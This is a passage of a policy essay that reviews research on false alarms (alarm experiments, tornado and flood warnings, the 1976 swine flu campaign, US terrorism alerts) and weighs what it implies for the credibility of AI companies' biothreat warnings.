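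When the evidence for a warning is secret, listeners are in the same position as the students in the first experiment, with only a general opinion of the source to go on. Students with equally unreliable alarms behaved quite differently once they could check, so secrecy itself can make a doubtful source easy to ignore. Many people try to check when they can. In the town of Carnation, where a siren has repeatedly sounded by mistake, a resident told Nautilus that at the next alarm she would have waited to find out whether it was real. A legislator who hears that a model helped volunteers plan a weapon has no comparable way to find out.

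Even a warning that outsiders could check might still be subject to the cry-wolf effect, because policymakers, like the students in the fourth experiment, have many other tasks. The heat image also removed all doubt, which an outside reviewer's endorsement would not do. Manzey and colleagues leave open how much doubt a check must remove before people will bother with it.

### False alarms on freezing roads

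LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested advice from a forecaster instead of a red light. They had 354 psychology students play a contractor who protects a town's roads from ice. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt before a frost cost $5,000, so salting paid off whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. The students made this decision for 60 nights, and the temperature fell to freezing on 18 of them.

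Most of the students also had a computer aid that told them whether to salt. The researchers set it to advise salting once the chance of frost reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. Half of the students with an aid also saw the chance of frost. The table combines both halves, using figures from LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), which reports the experiment in more detail. The compliance ratio compares how often students followed the advice with how often students without an aid made the same choices, so a ratio of 1 means the advice had no effect.

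| Aid advises salting from | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Frosts it caught, of 18 | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 18 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 16 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 12 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 7 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Trust fell as false alarms became more common, but only by 0.43 points between the extremes, less than half the typical difference between one student and another. Students who received the most false alarms also made the costliest decisions, by about $40 a night. LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect moderate, and Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) quotes their conclusion that false alarms may be "a subtle contributing factor" when people disregard weather warnings.

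That estimate has two weaknesses. In every group, more than half of the advice to salt was wrong, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a source goes from mostly right to mostly wrong. The aid with the most false alarms also gave the most advice, 56 times against 15, so fatigue may account for some of the decline.

Students with the 40% aid reported the highest trust but followed the advice least, probably because it missed 11 of the 18 frosts. This comparison does not support Premise 5's assumption that a listener who trusts a source less will also respond less. Night by night, however, students reported more trust when they followed the advice than when they went against it.

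The researchers also compared two ways of getting people to follow advice. Raising the aid's threshold from 20% to 30% to cut false alarms made no significant difference to decisions, trust or compliance. When they instead kept the threshold at 20% and showed the chance of frost next to the advice, the average expected cost fell from $1,050 to $991 a night and the compliance ratio rose from 1.11 to 1.20. Trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83, though that change was only marginally significant. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the higher threshold reduced the share of false alarms by only four percentage points, but raising it further would have meant missing more frosts.

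Showing the probability likely helped because the advice alone hid large differences in risk. The chance of frost ranged from 8% to 51%, and the same advice to salt could mean a 20% chance or a 51% chance. A student who knows that the chance is 20% can decide whether salting is worth $1,000, and has no reason to call the forecast wrong when the night stays mild. LeClerc suggests that people like to have the advice but apply their own tolerance for risk.

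Stating a probability can also reduce caution when the danger is unlikely. In earlier experiments with the same task, students who saw a chance of frost between about 17% and 23% salted less often than students who saw only a temperature, although salting was the better choice. Someone who believes that a biological disaster has a 5% chance, and that this justifies expensive precautions, might therefore prompt less action by stating the number.

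Two other findings from those experiments support the critics. When an aid was wrong on 25 of the 42 nights it advised salting, students abandoned it after only three nights on average. Students who received inaccurate forecasts first and more accurate ones later did not regain their trust.

### Firm advice, probabilities or both

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, studied the same choice between advice and probabilities in a simpler game, which 240 students played for 100 rounds each. In every round, a student risked losing 100 tokens and could pay to remove the risk. Protection cost 75 tokens for half of the students and 25 for the other half. All of them knew that the loss would happen in about half of the rounds. Without further information, it made sense to take the risk when protection cost 75 tokens and to buy protection when it cost 25.

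Some students received a forecast for each round, as firm advice, a probability or both. A forecast is most valuable when following it means breaking a habit, which Bolton and Katok call the "siren" action. The table gives the share of these rounds in which students broke their habit.

| Forecast | Protection costs 75, forecast favours paying | Protection costs 25, forecast favours the risk |
|---|---|---|
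| None | 22% | 28% |
| Advice only | 62% | 68% |
| Advice and probability | 82% | 91% |
| Probability only | 88% | 94% |

The column for expensive protection is the closest to a biothreat warning, since listeners do nothing by habit and heeding the warning is expensive. When the forecast went against the habit, students followed advice alone much less often than a probability. When it confirmed the habit, they followed advice more often, in 86% or 87% of rounds against 81% or 78% for a probability.

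Bolton and Katok attributed much of the gap to the cry-wolf effect. They counted any forecast that pointed the wrong way in hindsight as a false alarm, including an all-clear before a loss, and estimated how each additional false alarm changed a student's next decision. False alarms made students less likely to follow a call to break the habit under every kind of forecast, and the decline was steepest when the forecast gave only advice.

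Based on their estimates, suppose a student who would follow a siren forecast 80% of the time had experienced ten more false alarms over the same number of rounds. Compliance would fall to about 70% if the forecasts included probabilities and to about 61% if they consisted only of advice. Each false alarm lowers compliance slightly, and the student would still follow most forecasts.

The same analysis separates the effect of inaccuracy from that of repetition. With the number of false alarms held constant, students were more likely to follow siren forecasts in later rounds, so repetition alone did not make them less responsive, at least over a session of about 45 minutes.

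A second study, with 118 students, tested whether explaining the advice would help. Some students read how the advice weighed the cost of protection against the expected loss. The explanation slightly weakened the cry-wolf effect, but less than showing the probability did, and it did not significantly raise the share of students who followed the forecasts. Mackie's note concerns a different remedy, which is to explain why a particular alarm was false.

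Bolton and Katok suspect that the damage depends on the gap between how certain a forecast sounds and how reliable it turns out to be. Firm advice sounds certain, so a failure counts against it more than against a 75% forecast. They also think that people who stop believing a forecast do what they would have done without it, as Bayes' rule implies they should once a source loses all credibility. A policymaker who has done little about biological weapons would then continue to do little.

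Company warnings about AI often give neither a probability nor advice. A company may say it "cannot rule out" uplift without saying how likely that uplift is, and usually without saying what a legislator should do. None of these experiments tested such a statement. It may sound less certain than advice and so lose less trust after a year in which nothing happens, but it also lacks the number that helped students decide when to act.

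### From student volunteers to policymakers

The experimenters made sure that people knew which alarms were false, or at least how many. Bolton and Katok's students learned the outcome after each round, and Manzey and colleagues gave participants exact counts. Nobody can tell a policymaker how many of the last ten AI-biothreat warnings were false. Anyone who applies these experiments to such warnings therefore takes premise 3 for granted, that listeners have come to regard the earlier warnings as false. The experiments can support premise 4 only for listeners who already regard the earlier warnings as false.

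These experiments suggest that a bad reputation can last without new failures. In the first of Manzey and colleagues' experiments, the buzzer stopped after practice, yet students with unreliable alarms kept ignoring them, and did so more in the second hundred containers than in the first. A policymaker who has decided that AI-biothreat warnings are hype might likewise keep ignoring them through years in which nothing confirms or refutes them.

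Students in these experiments also made between 60 and 200 decisions in one sitting, about a single kind of event and with a single source of advice, whereas AI-biothreat warnings come from many people over several years. A handful of false alarms would hardly matter to policymakers who behaved like Bolton and Katok's students, but would be enough to make them stop listening if they behaved like the students who gave up on LeClerc's aid after three nights. The two groups may have differed because LeClerc's students still had a temperature forecast to fall back on, while Bolton and Katok's had nothing better than the average. Policymakers have other advisers, which would make it easier for them to drop a warner they doubt.

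The stakes were also small. Students could win or lose a few dollars or euros, and in the control room a missed fault cost no more than a needless repair. Manzey and colleagues say this may have led students to ignore more alarms than people would in a real plant, where a missed fault can be a disaster. An undetected biological attack would be far worse than an unnecessary rule on DNA orders, which should make policymakers more tolerant of false alarms than the students were. But students could act on a control-room alarm with a click, whereas a new law takes months of work and creates opponents.

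Laboratory volunteers must at least look at each alarm, whereas an official can leave a briefing unopened, so these experiments provide little evidence about habituation. They also barely test fatigue, apart from Bolton and Katok's separate count of rounds. Research on terrorism alerts is closer in subject to AI-biothreat warnings. *Underestimating terrorism threat*, by De Vries, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz, reviews psychological mechanisms through which such alerts can lead the public to underestimate the risk of an attack. The paper is theoretical, so it has no measured effect to compare with the others.

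The students in these experiments had no reason to suspect that a red light or a frost forecast served someone else's interests. Bolton and Katok told theirs that following the advice would earn the most money on average. A legislator who hears a warning from an AI company may distrust its motives from the start, even if it has never raised a false alarm. The experiments may therefore underestimate distrust of such a company, but they offer no evidence that its earlier warnings caused that distrust.

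## False alarms in tornado, hurricane and flood warnings

Unlike volunteers in a laboratory, people who hear a siren at home must judge for themselves which alarms are false, and a wrong guess can kill them. Most of the evidence on how they respond comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. The National Weather Service, which issues the warnings, counts one as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. It keeps records by county, so researchers can compare the local false alarm ratio with what residents think and do.

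### Evidence that false alarms do harm

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) estimated how deaths and injuries from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 varied with the area's false alarm ratio. The estimates held constant factors such as the tornado's strength and the length of advance warning. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more.

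Simmons and Sutter infer from casualties, not direct observation, that people ignore warnings, and areas with unreliable warnings may differ in other ways. In the Southeast, for example, tornadoes often strike at night and many people live in mobile homes. If a regression only partly accounts for such differences, some of the deaths it attributes to false alarms have other causes. Forecasters have still acted on the concern. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that they now wait for stronger signs before issuing a warning, which means fewer false alarms but more missed tornadoes. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit.

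*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) used a survey to examine whether false alarms affect behaviour through trust, which casualty figures do not measure. A 2013 conference presentation of the project described an internet survey of 4,006 residents of tornado-prone regions and a plan to compare their answers with official warning records. The paper traced people's opinions of the warning system's accuracy partly to what had happened where they lived, and found that false alarms lowered those opinions. People who thought the system inaccurate tended to trust the Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say that they would protect themselves if they received a hypothetical warning. Together, these results support premises 3, 4 and 5. However, the responses were to an imaginary warning, and someone who dislikes government agencies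 might both call their warnings inaccurate and say that they would ignore them.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people what they had done after a tornado or tornado warning in their county. They completed 804 telephone interviews with households in 17 counties between 2008 and 2010, each within a few weeks of the event. Residents of counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. A ratio ten percentage points higher lowered the estimated odds of acting by 18%. If 70% of residents would act in one county, about 66% would in a similar county with a ratio ten points higher. The same increase lowered the estimated odds of taking shelter, as opposed to doing nothing, by 39%.

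Some other differences between households mattered more than the false alarm rate. Having no family emergency plan lowered the odds of acting on a warning by 54%, the same reduction as a 38-percentage-point increase in the false alarm rate.

Trainor and colleagues called their result the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between false alarm ratios and protective behaviour, but urged significant caution in interpreting it. Their response rate was only 11%, and 31% of the people they interviewed were over 65, compared with 13% of residents in the counties surveyed. Everyone in a county also shares one false alarm ratio, so the 804 interviews allow a comparison of only 17 local ratios. Each ratio included the year of the storm, so a county that several tornadoes had just hit would have a lower one. Its residents would also have faced a more obvious danger, which could explain why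 more of them took shelter.

### Evidence of little or no effect

Most earlier researchers had found no cry-wolf effect. According to a review by Trainor and colleagues, Dow and Cutter (1998) studied responses to repeated hurricane evacuation orders and found that false alarms did not significantly affect people's decisions to evacuate again. The review lists similar findings for floods and for the 2002 Colorado wildfires.

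Trainor and colleagues also cite Atwood and Major (1998), who studied a prediction that a large earthquake would strike the New Madrid fault zone, in the central United States, in early December 1990. No such earthquake occurred, and because the public warning had given a place and a date, its failure was obvious. Trainor and colleagues still list Atwood and Major among the researchers who found that false alarms had little influence on how people viewed or responded to later warnings.

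The largest recent study on this side, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed more than 4,000 residents of 12 southeastern states online in the summer of 2016. About a quarter of them lived in mobile homes. The researchers matched each person's postcode to the county's warnings over the previous five years. Neither the county's false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action after a past warning. The second result counts against warning fatigue, but the counties had averaged only about 13 warnings in five years, which may be too few to cause it.

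Lim and colleagues are unlikely to have found no effect simply because their study was too small. Their margins of error imply that ten more points of false alarms could have lowered the odds of acting by at most about 3% in one pair of surveys and 6% in the other. Trainor and colleagues' estimate of 18% has a margin running from 6% to 29%, so the two studies' ranges barely overlap. A better objection is that the southeastern counties all had poor records. On average 87% of their tornado warnings had been false, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. Lim and colleagues were mostly comparing bad records with worse ones, as LeClerc and Joslyn did in their road-salting experiment, and residents may not notice the difference between 80% and 95% false alarms.

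### Why the studies disagree

Some of the conflict comes from how researchers measured false alarms. They can use the official record or ask people how common they think false alarms are. Jauernic and van den Broeke (2017) asked 640 Nebraska undergraduates in an online questionnaire. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021) report in *Socio-meteorology* that the odds that a student would take shelter fell by nearly 1% for each additional percentage point of warnings the student believed to be false. Lim and colleagues asked a similar question and found an effect of almost the same size in the opposite direction. The table converts each result to a difference of ten percentage points.

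| Study | Measure of false alarms | Odds of protective action |
|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | County record | 18% lower |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 1 and 2 | County record | 6% higher, within the margin of error |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 3 and 4 | County record | 3% higher, within the margin of error |
| Lim and colleagues, all surveys | Residents' own rating | 8% higher |
| Jauernic and van den Broeke | Students' own estimate | About 9% lower |

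People's estimates of how often warnings are false alarms have little to do with the official record. Lim and colleagues' respondents put the false alarm ratio in their area at 39% on average, less than half the true figure. The correlation between a person's estimate and the county's record was about 0.01. Trainor and colleagues asked people to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 ("never") to 10, and 65% answered 1 or 2, although most of their areas had ratios above 50%. Many of those people had just lived through a real tornado, which may have improved their opinion of the forecasters. Ripberger and colleagues found that opinions of accuracy partly reflect local experience, but the weak correlation of 0.075 in Trainor and colleagues' study suggests that the official ratio plays only a small part.

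Forecasters can also warn too weakly until it is too late. In October 2018, flash floods killed 15 people in the Aude, a department in southern France. Adam (2020) recounts in *VigiFlood* that forecasters had issued an orange alert, the second-highest level, and raised it to red only after several towns had flooded. A spokesman for the interior ministry said on television that forecasters used orange so often that people no longer took it into account. The Aude had had only three orange alerts for rain and flooding that year. The most recent, a few days earlier, had come with rain that saturated the ground and made the next flood worse, so residents had more reason to heed the new alert.

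Trust in the forecaster probably also affects how common people think false alarms are. In Trainor and colleagues' interviews, people who trusted their local weather providers more thought false alarms were rarer, even after allowing for the county's actual false-alarm ratio. This result is equally consistent with false alarms reducing trust, as critics of AI-biothreat warnings assume, and with distrust leading people to regard more warnings as false. Trainor and colleagues suspect that each affects the other, but they interviewed each person only once, so they cannot tell which came first.

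People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that did not happen, which is close to the official meaning. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have issued, and some of them said forecasters had lied. About 7% meant a siren test or malfunction, and 2% said false alarms do not exist because every tornado warning has some justification. But people's definitions did not reliably predict whether they took protective action.

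Lim and colleagues' respondents seem to have had something other than the official ratio in mind when they rated false alarms. Their ratings of false alarms and of accuracy were almost unrelated, even though if 80% of warnings are false, only 20% can be accurate. The question also asked how *frequent* false alarms were, and someone who lives where storms are common might say "very" while considering each warning sensible. That person would also have good reason to keep a shelter ready, which may be why people who reported more false alarms also reported more protective action.

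People's stated intentions also add to the conflicting evidence. In Lim and colleagues' survey, 58% of respondents said that after a false alarm they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would be more likely to second-guess them. These are predictions of their own behavior, and many people like to think of themselves as careful. Respondents also reported much more relief and gratitude, and no more anger, when a warning turned out to be false than during the warning itself. Mackie writes that people can feel foolish after responding to a false alarm, but embarrassment in the survey rose by only 0.12 on a five-point scale.

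Reports of past behaviour differ in quality. Trainor and colleagues called people within weeks of a particular storm, while Lim and colleagues asked about past alerts that people might remember poorly.

The effect probably also depends on the number of false alarms and whether any true ones came between them. The New Madrid prediction failed once, whereas the dam siren in Carnation, a town near Seattle, gave eight false alarms in four years. The mayor told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming, but the director of the senior centre said the experience had left her staff better prepared. After Hawaii's mistaken missile alert in 2018, at least one resident said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be readier next time.

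Researchers can also mistake other obstacles, such as having nowhere to shelter, for disbelief. Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that struck southern Georgia on the same day in January 2017 and killed 16 people. The local forecast office had issued more than 25 tornado warnings that day, yet these residents followed the threat closely and adjusted their plans as it changed, which suggests that repetition alone does not make people complacent. Many of them had nowhere safe to go. Most of the dead had lived in two mobile-home parks without storm shelters. The interviews probably understate complacency, because people who ignored the warnings altogether may have been among those who died, but they still show that a failure to take shelter is weak evidence of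 lost trust.

### Explaining a false alarm afterwards

If many people would accept a false alarm they considered reasonable, an agency might protect its credibility by explaining what went wrong. Mackie writes that information after the event can make people more willing to accept repeated false alarms, and she advises agencies to say what they do not know as well as what they do. She compares a well-made warning to fire insurance, which people do not consider a mistake when their house does not burn down.

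In June 2026, Wellington, New Zealand, declared a local emergency before a forecast swell, and hundreds of people left their homes. The forecast of large waves was correct, and one buoy recorded a wave of about 10 metres. But damage on shore was limited, and commentators asked whether the city had overreacted. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick argue in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* that precaution looks like overreaction whenever it succeeds or the hazard turns out milder than forecast. They want agencies to justify their decisions openly and publish a review after each event, as California requires, though they add that such reviews tend to cover what the agency learned and do less to win public trust. According to their summary of the research, people remain willing to respond after false alarms as long as they understand the basis for the warning.

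There is less direct evidence that explaining false alarms helps than the advice suggests. Mackie's guidance note and the commentary by Eaves and colleagues did not measure how an explanation affects people's response to the next warning. Bolton and Katok's students read why the advice they were given made sense, but became only slightly more forgiving of its errors. American tornado warnings have provided little evidence because, according to Trainor and colleagues, the Weather Service has no regular way of telling the public that a warning was false, or why.

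Some people will not accept an explanation from an institution they already distrust. When a cyclone approached New Zealand's North Island in April 2026, one mayor in the Hawke's Bay region refused to join his neighbours in declaring an emergency and suggested that the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. Eaves and colleagues call this "institutional trust fatigue", and issuing fewer warnings would do little to reduce it.

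### A model of trust in flood warnings

Surveys at a single moment cannot show trust rising and falling over years, so Sawada and colleagues simulated the process for a community behind a flood defence. In their model, trust in the warning system changes after each warning or flood:

- it rises after a warning that a flood follows;
- it falls after a false alarm;
- it falls after a flood that came without a warning;
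- it stays the same when there is neither a warning nor a flood.

The community also has a memory of past floods, which grows with the damage they do and fades in years without any. Its preparedness combines the two:

preparedness = γ × memory + (1 − γ) × trust

The weight γ is a number between 0 and 1, and Sawada and colleagues set it at 0.5, so that memory and trust count equally. Preparedness reduces damage only when a warning comes before the flood:

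damage = damage without a warning × α^preparedness

Here α is the share of the damage that remains when a fully prepared community gets a warning. If α were 0.25, for example, a warning would cut the damage to a quarter with full preparedness and to a half with a preparedness of 0.5, and would leave it unchanged with a preparedness of zero.

In one simulation, false alarms between years 430 and 440 reduced trust in warnings. When a severe flood came in year 452, it did more damage, despite an accurate warning, than in a version of the model where preparedness depended on memory alone. Sawada and colleagues conclude that forecasters should hold back some doubtful warnings even if precautions cost nothing, because each false alarm adds to the damage from later floods. Trust matters most where high levees make floods rare, because memories fade and forecasters have few chances to show that their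 warnings are accurate.

Sawada and colleagues assumed that false alarms lower trust, so their simulation does not show that the cry-wolf effect exists. Tornado warnings give some reason to doubt the assumption. If missed events are ignored, trust in this model can hold steady only if each correct warning restores as much trust as the false alarms between correct warnings remove. When three in four warnings are false, a correct warning would have to raise trust three times as much as a false one lowers it. In the southeastern counties, where 87% are false, it would have to raise trust about seven times as much.

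When Lim and colleagues asked southeastern residents how accurate tornado warnings were, the average answer was about 65%. Paul Slovic, a psychologist whose work on risk Adam summarises, argues that trust builds slowly and collapses quickly. If he is right and every false alarm reduces trust, these residents should have lost nearly all trust in the warnings long ago. The most likely explanation for their remaining trust is that most of them do not hold most false alarms against the forecaster, because they saw the dark sky or were relieved.

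### Warnings that never resolve

Nobody can repeat Simmons and Sutter's study for AI-biothreat warnings, because no official record shows which ones were false, but perceptions of false alarms can still be compared. The Weather Service doesn't tell people that a tornado warning was false, so residents form an impression from the sky, the news and their opinion of the forecaster, and that impression is barely related to the actual false-alarm ratio. A legislator's impression of how often AI companies have been wrong is unlikely to be more accurate, and trust in the companies probably influences it. If so, a company that issued fewer warnings might gain little credibility with people who already dislike it.

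About one tornado warning in four comes before an actual tornado, and everyone in the county hears about it. The public has not seen a warning about AI and biological weapons confirmed in this way. The Carnation siren is similar, since it has never sounded before a real dam failure. Lim told Nautilus that how people respond to tornado alarms, in regions used to them, may be a poor guide to how they would respond to an unprecedented dam breach.

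In Sawada and colleagues' model, much then depends on premise 3, that listeners count unconfirmed warnings as false. The model has no category for a warning whose outcome stays unknown. Suppose that trust starts at 0.8, that each warning counted as false lowers it by 0.05, and that nobody remembers a biological attack, so memory is zero. These numbers are also invented. After ten such warnings, trust is 0.3 and preparedness has fallen from 0.4 to 0.15. With α at 0.25, an attack that came after an accurate warning would then do 81% of its full damage, compared with 57% before the ten warnings. If listeners instead count the ten warnings as unknown, trust stays at 0.8 and the damage stays at 57%. Without confirmed warnings to raise it, trust in this model can only fall or stay the same.

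Explaining a warning afterwards also requires a known outcome. Wellington's officials could point to the buoy and the tide, but an AI company's warning of uplift may never have one.

Most people in these studies were residents protecting themselves and their families within minutes or hours, who lose little by an unnecessary trip to the cellar. The few officials in the studies are closer to the audience for AI-biothreat warnings. The French spokesman thought orange alerts were too common in a year with three of them, and the New Zealand mayor turned an emergency declaration into a political argument. Neither man seems to have been counting false alarms, but two anecdotes cannot establish how officials usually respond.

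Demuth and colleagues' interviews also suggest caution about treating a legislature's inaction as proof that warnings have lost their credibility. Residents of the mobile-home parks could believe a warning and still have nowhere to shelter, and legislators who believe one may similarly have no bill to vote for.

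## Earlier alarms about biological attack and pandemics

Officials and scientists raised alarms about pandemics and biological attack long before chatbots existed, and several of the threats they warned about never materialized or did much less harm than people had feared. As with AI-biothreat warnings, the audience included legislators and local officials, and the danger was rare enough that few of them had experienced it. Each alarm also came with something else that could have reduced trust in the people who raised it, such as a war or a vaccine with side effects, so none of these cases isolates the effect of a failed warning.

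### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976, laboratories identified an unusual influenza virus in recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the 1918 pandemic virus, and blood tests showed that it had infected more than 200 recruits. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insider account of the response. A government advisory committee concluded that a pandemic was possible. Manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilised hen's eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, so waiting would have delayed production by several months. The Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, argued in a memo that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford agreed and announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

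The public could check far more of this than it can of an AI company's warning. The CDC published the virus findings in its weekly bulletin, a *New York Times* reporter covered the committee's sessions, and Congress held four hearings. But senior health officials refused to put a number on the chance of a pandemic because they considered such estimates unscientific. One adviser asked what evidence would make them change course, and nobody worked out an answer. So the warning that a pandemic was possible could not be proved wrong, even though the evidence for it was public.

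The virus did not spread beyond the base. Vaccine makers refused to release their stocks until the government protected them from lawsuits, and Sencer and Millar think this convinced many people that something was wrong with the vaccine. The campaign still reached 45 million people in ten weeks. Doctors then reported that some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* puts the number at 450, or one in 100,000. With no sign of the virus to justify even a small risk, officials stopped the campaign on 16 December.

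Four days later, a *New York Times* opinion article called the campaign a fiasco and blamed political expediency and the self-interest of health officials. The committee had said only that a pandemic was possible, and one year without a pandemic could not refute that. At least some commentators still treated the warning as false, as premise 3 predicts, and looked for a motive. In February the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed the CDC's director, David Sencer. When Sencer and Millar write that overreaction is better than underreaction if lives are at stake, Sencer is defending his own decision.

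Two later warnings tested how much damage this had done. Early in 1977, a different strain broke out in a Miami nursing home while the moratorium on flu vaccines was still in force. In front of reporters and television cameras, Califano asked a panel of outside experts whether to resume vaccination, and he accepted their advice to do so for people at high risk. Newspapers praised the decision, and *The Washington Post* was nearly as impressed by how openly he had made it. A year later, a mild strain known as Russian flu reached the United States, and the government asked Congress for $15 million to vaccinate high-risk groups. Some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed that the plan came from the same people who had produced the swine flu program.

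The senators' reaction is direct evidence for premises 4 and 5, since they held the old alarm against the people making a new request. The evidence is weak, though, because the subcommittee had many reasons to be careful with money. *Discover* claims more broadly that the affair set off a lasting backlash against flu vaccination and may have weakened the government's response to AIDS. *Swine flu of 1976* (2009) is an interview about the campaign's lessons with Harvey Fineberg, who wrote a 1978 study of it. According to the introduction, public health credibility suffered. Guillain-Barré syndrome could explain such a backlash even if the pandemic's failure to appear played no part.

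The same alarm also left the government better prepared. According to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, officials before 1976 mostly waited until a new virus had appeared to plan for a pandemic. By late 1977, staff from the CDC and two other federal bodies had set up a group to plan for the next one, and proposed vaccinating high-risk people every year so that a delivery system would already exist. The 1976 campaign had also built a surveillance system sensitive enough to detect a very rare side effect. The episode did not stop later warnings. In 2005, Senators Barack Obama and Richard Lugar published an article urging action against a flu pandemic, and federal officials were drafting a new plan.

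### Smallpox and Iraq

In December 2002, as the United States prepared for war with Iraq, President George W. Bush announced that soldiers and health workers would receive smallpox vaccine, in case an enemy had kept the virus after doctors eradicated the disease. The government hoped about 500,000 civilian health workers would volunteer, but about 40,000 did. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for producing biological agents. The public could not check Powell's claim or the likelihood of a smallpox attack.

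Powell's claim is one of the few claims about biological weapons based on secret intelligence that outsiders eventually tested. After the invasion, an American-led team searched Iraq, and in 2004 it reported that it had found no stocks of biological weapons. Because the claim was refuted, people who lost trust in intelligence agencies over it had a much better reason than if it had only gone unconfirmed.

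Most of the health workers who turned down the smallpox vaccine had decided before the search for weapons in Iraq produced any results, so the search cannot explain their refusal. They refused because the vaccine occasionally causes serious harm, including inflammation of the heart, and because nobody had seen a case of smallpox for more than twenty years. Their response shows how few people will accept a personal risk because of a threat they cannot see, even before anyone has raised a false alarm. The war also divided the country along party lines, so a later fall in trust could reflect opposition to the war as much as anger over the weapons claims.

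### The colour-coded terrorism alerts

The Homeland Security Advisory System, which the White House announced in March 2002, rated the risk of a terrorist attack in five colours from green to red. It covered terrorism in general, but it is the best-documented case of officials repeatedly issuing warnings without showing their evidence. From 2002 to mid-2007 the national level never fell below yellow, and officials raised it eight times to orange, meaning a high risk of attack. None of these alerts ended with police breaking up a terrorist cell. Officials publicly linked only one, in August 2004, to later arrests, and there is no evidence the alert led to them.

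Shapiro and Cohen's *Color Bind* (2007) explains why the US color-coded terrorism alert system became less effective. The federal government could not order states, cities or companies to act, so it had to convince them that protection was worth the cost. It could do this by sharing specific intelligence, which might expose its sources, or by earning enough trust that they would act on its word alone. The paper uses Bayes' rule to describe how listeners reason. The more often the government issues alerts when no attack is coming, the less weight each alert carries.

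Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of an attack in any month is 1%, and that the government issues alerts before 80% of attacks and in 10% of months without one. After an alert, the chance of an attack is about 7.5%. If a run of alerts without an attack or an arrest convinces people that the government issues alerts in 30% of months without an attack, they would put the chance after the next alert at only 2.6%. Shapiro and Cohen consider this decline inherent in terrorism alerts, because the public cannot see an attack that officials prevented, and politicians who claim credit for preventing one may be making it up.

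They also divide the chance of an attack by the number of possible targets. If a 7.5% chance is spread equally over 1,000 sites, each site faces odds of about 1 in 13,000. If the alert names 50 banks, but the alert system has lost so much trust that the overall chance is only 2.6%, each bank's risk is still about seven times higher than under the trusted but general alert, so it has a much stronger reason to act. Specific information can therefore more than make up for lost trust, which limits premise 5. Most AI-biothreat warnings are closer to the general alert.

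Local officials responded less as the alerts continued. Police in Phoenix put officers on twelve-hour shifts for the first orange alert, in September 2002, but took no similar steps for later alerts. Utah raised its own alert level for the first alert but left it at yellow for later ones. New Jersey's leaders had once threatened to close the state's borders during a red alert, but the state's security report for 2004–05 mentioned the alert system only in passing.

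Other causes contributed from early on to what looks like a cry-wolf effect. Many cities had to pay for extra security themselves. Utah officials stayed at yellow because the later alerts gave them no specific information, and in a survey for a congressional advisory panel, 60% to 80% of state and local organisations wanted more detail about the type, place and timing of a threat. Ordinary people had never done much in response to alerts. In 2003 most could name the current colour, but only 9% said they had changed their routines because of an alert.

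Party politics probably damaged trust in the alerts at least as much as the absence of attacks did. In February 2003 the administration lowered the threat level from orange to yellow so that it could return to orange, rather than go to red, when the Iraq war began. President Bush's approval ratings rose by nearly three points after major terrorism warnings, and by August 2004 about 40% of Americans believed that officials raised the level at least partly for political reasons. Anyone who believed that had reason to doubt even a first alert. Officials had also decided in 2003 to raise the level only on credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack, but after the London bombings of July 2005 they raised it for public transport while saying that they had no such evidence.

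Shapiro and Cohen want the federal government to agree in advance with states and companies on what each threat level requires. They draw on research showing that people are more willing to follow an authority that uses fair procedures. At the time, Britain's security service, MI5, kept its threat levels from the public and warned people only when they could act to protect themselves.

One later alert did come with evidence. In August 2006, British police broke up a cell plotting to attack airliners, and the United States raised its alert to red for flights from Britain. Over the next five days, only six stories in the five major New York newspapers used the words "terror" and "alert" and mentioned the colour system. Reporters instead covered the plot and the new rules on hand luggage. They took a well-evidenced threat seriously despite the system's reputation, though passengers had to obey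 the rules whether or not they believed the warning.

In 2009, an official task force reported public indifference to the alert system at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst, according to Security Debrief. The government replaced the system in 2011. Grossman (2015) noted in *The Problem of Warning* that the new system had not yet issued an alert. Officials may have had no threat specific enough to justify one, or they may have learned to fear looking foolish.

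### BioWatch

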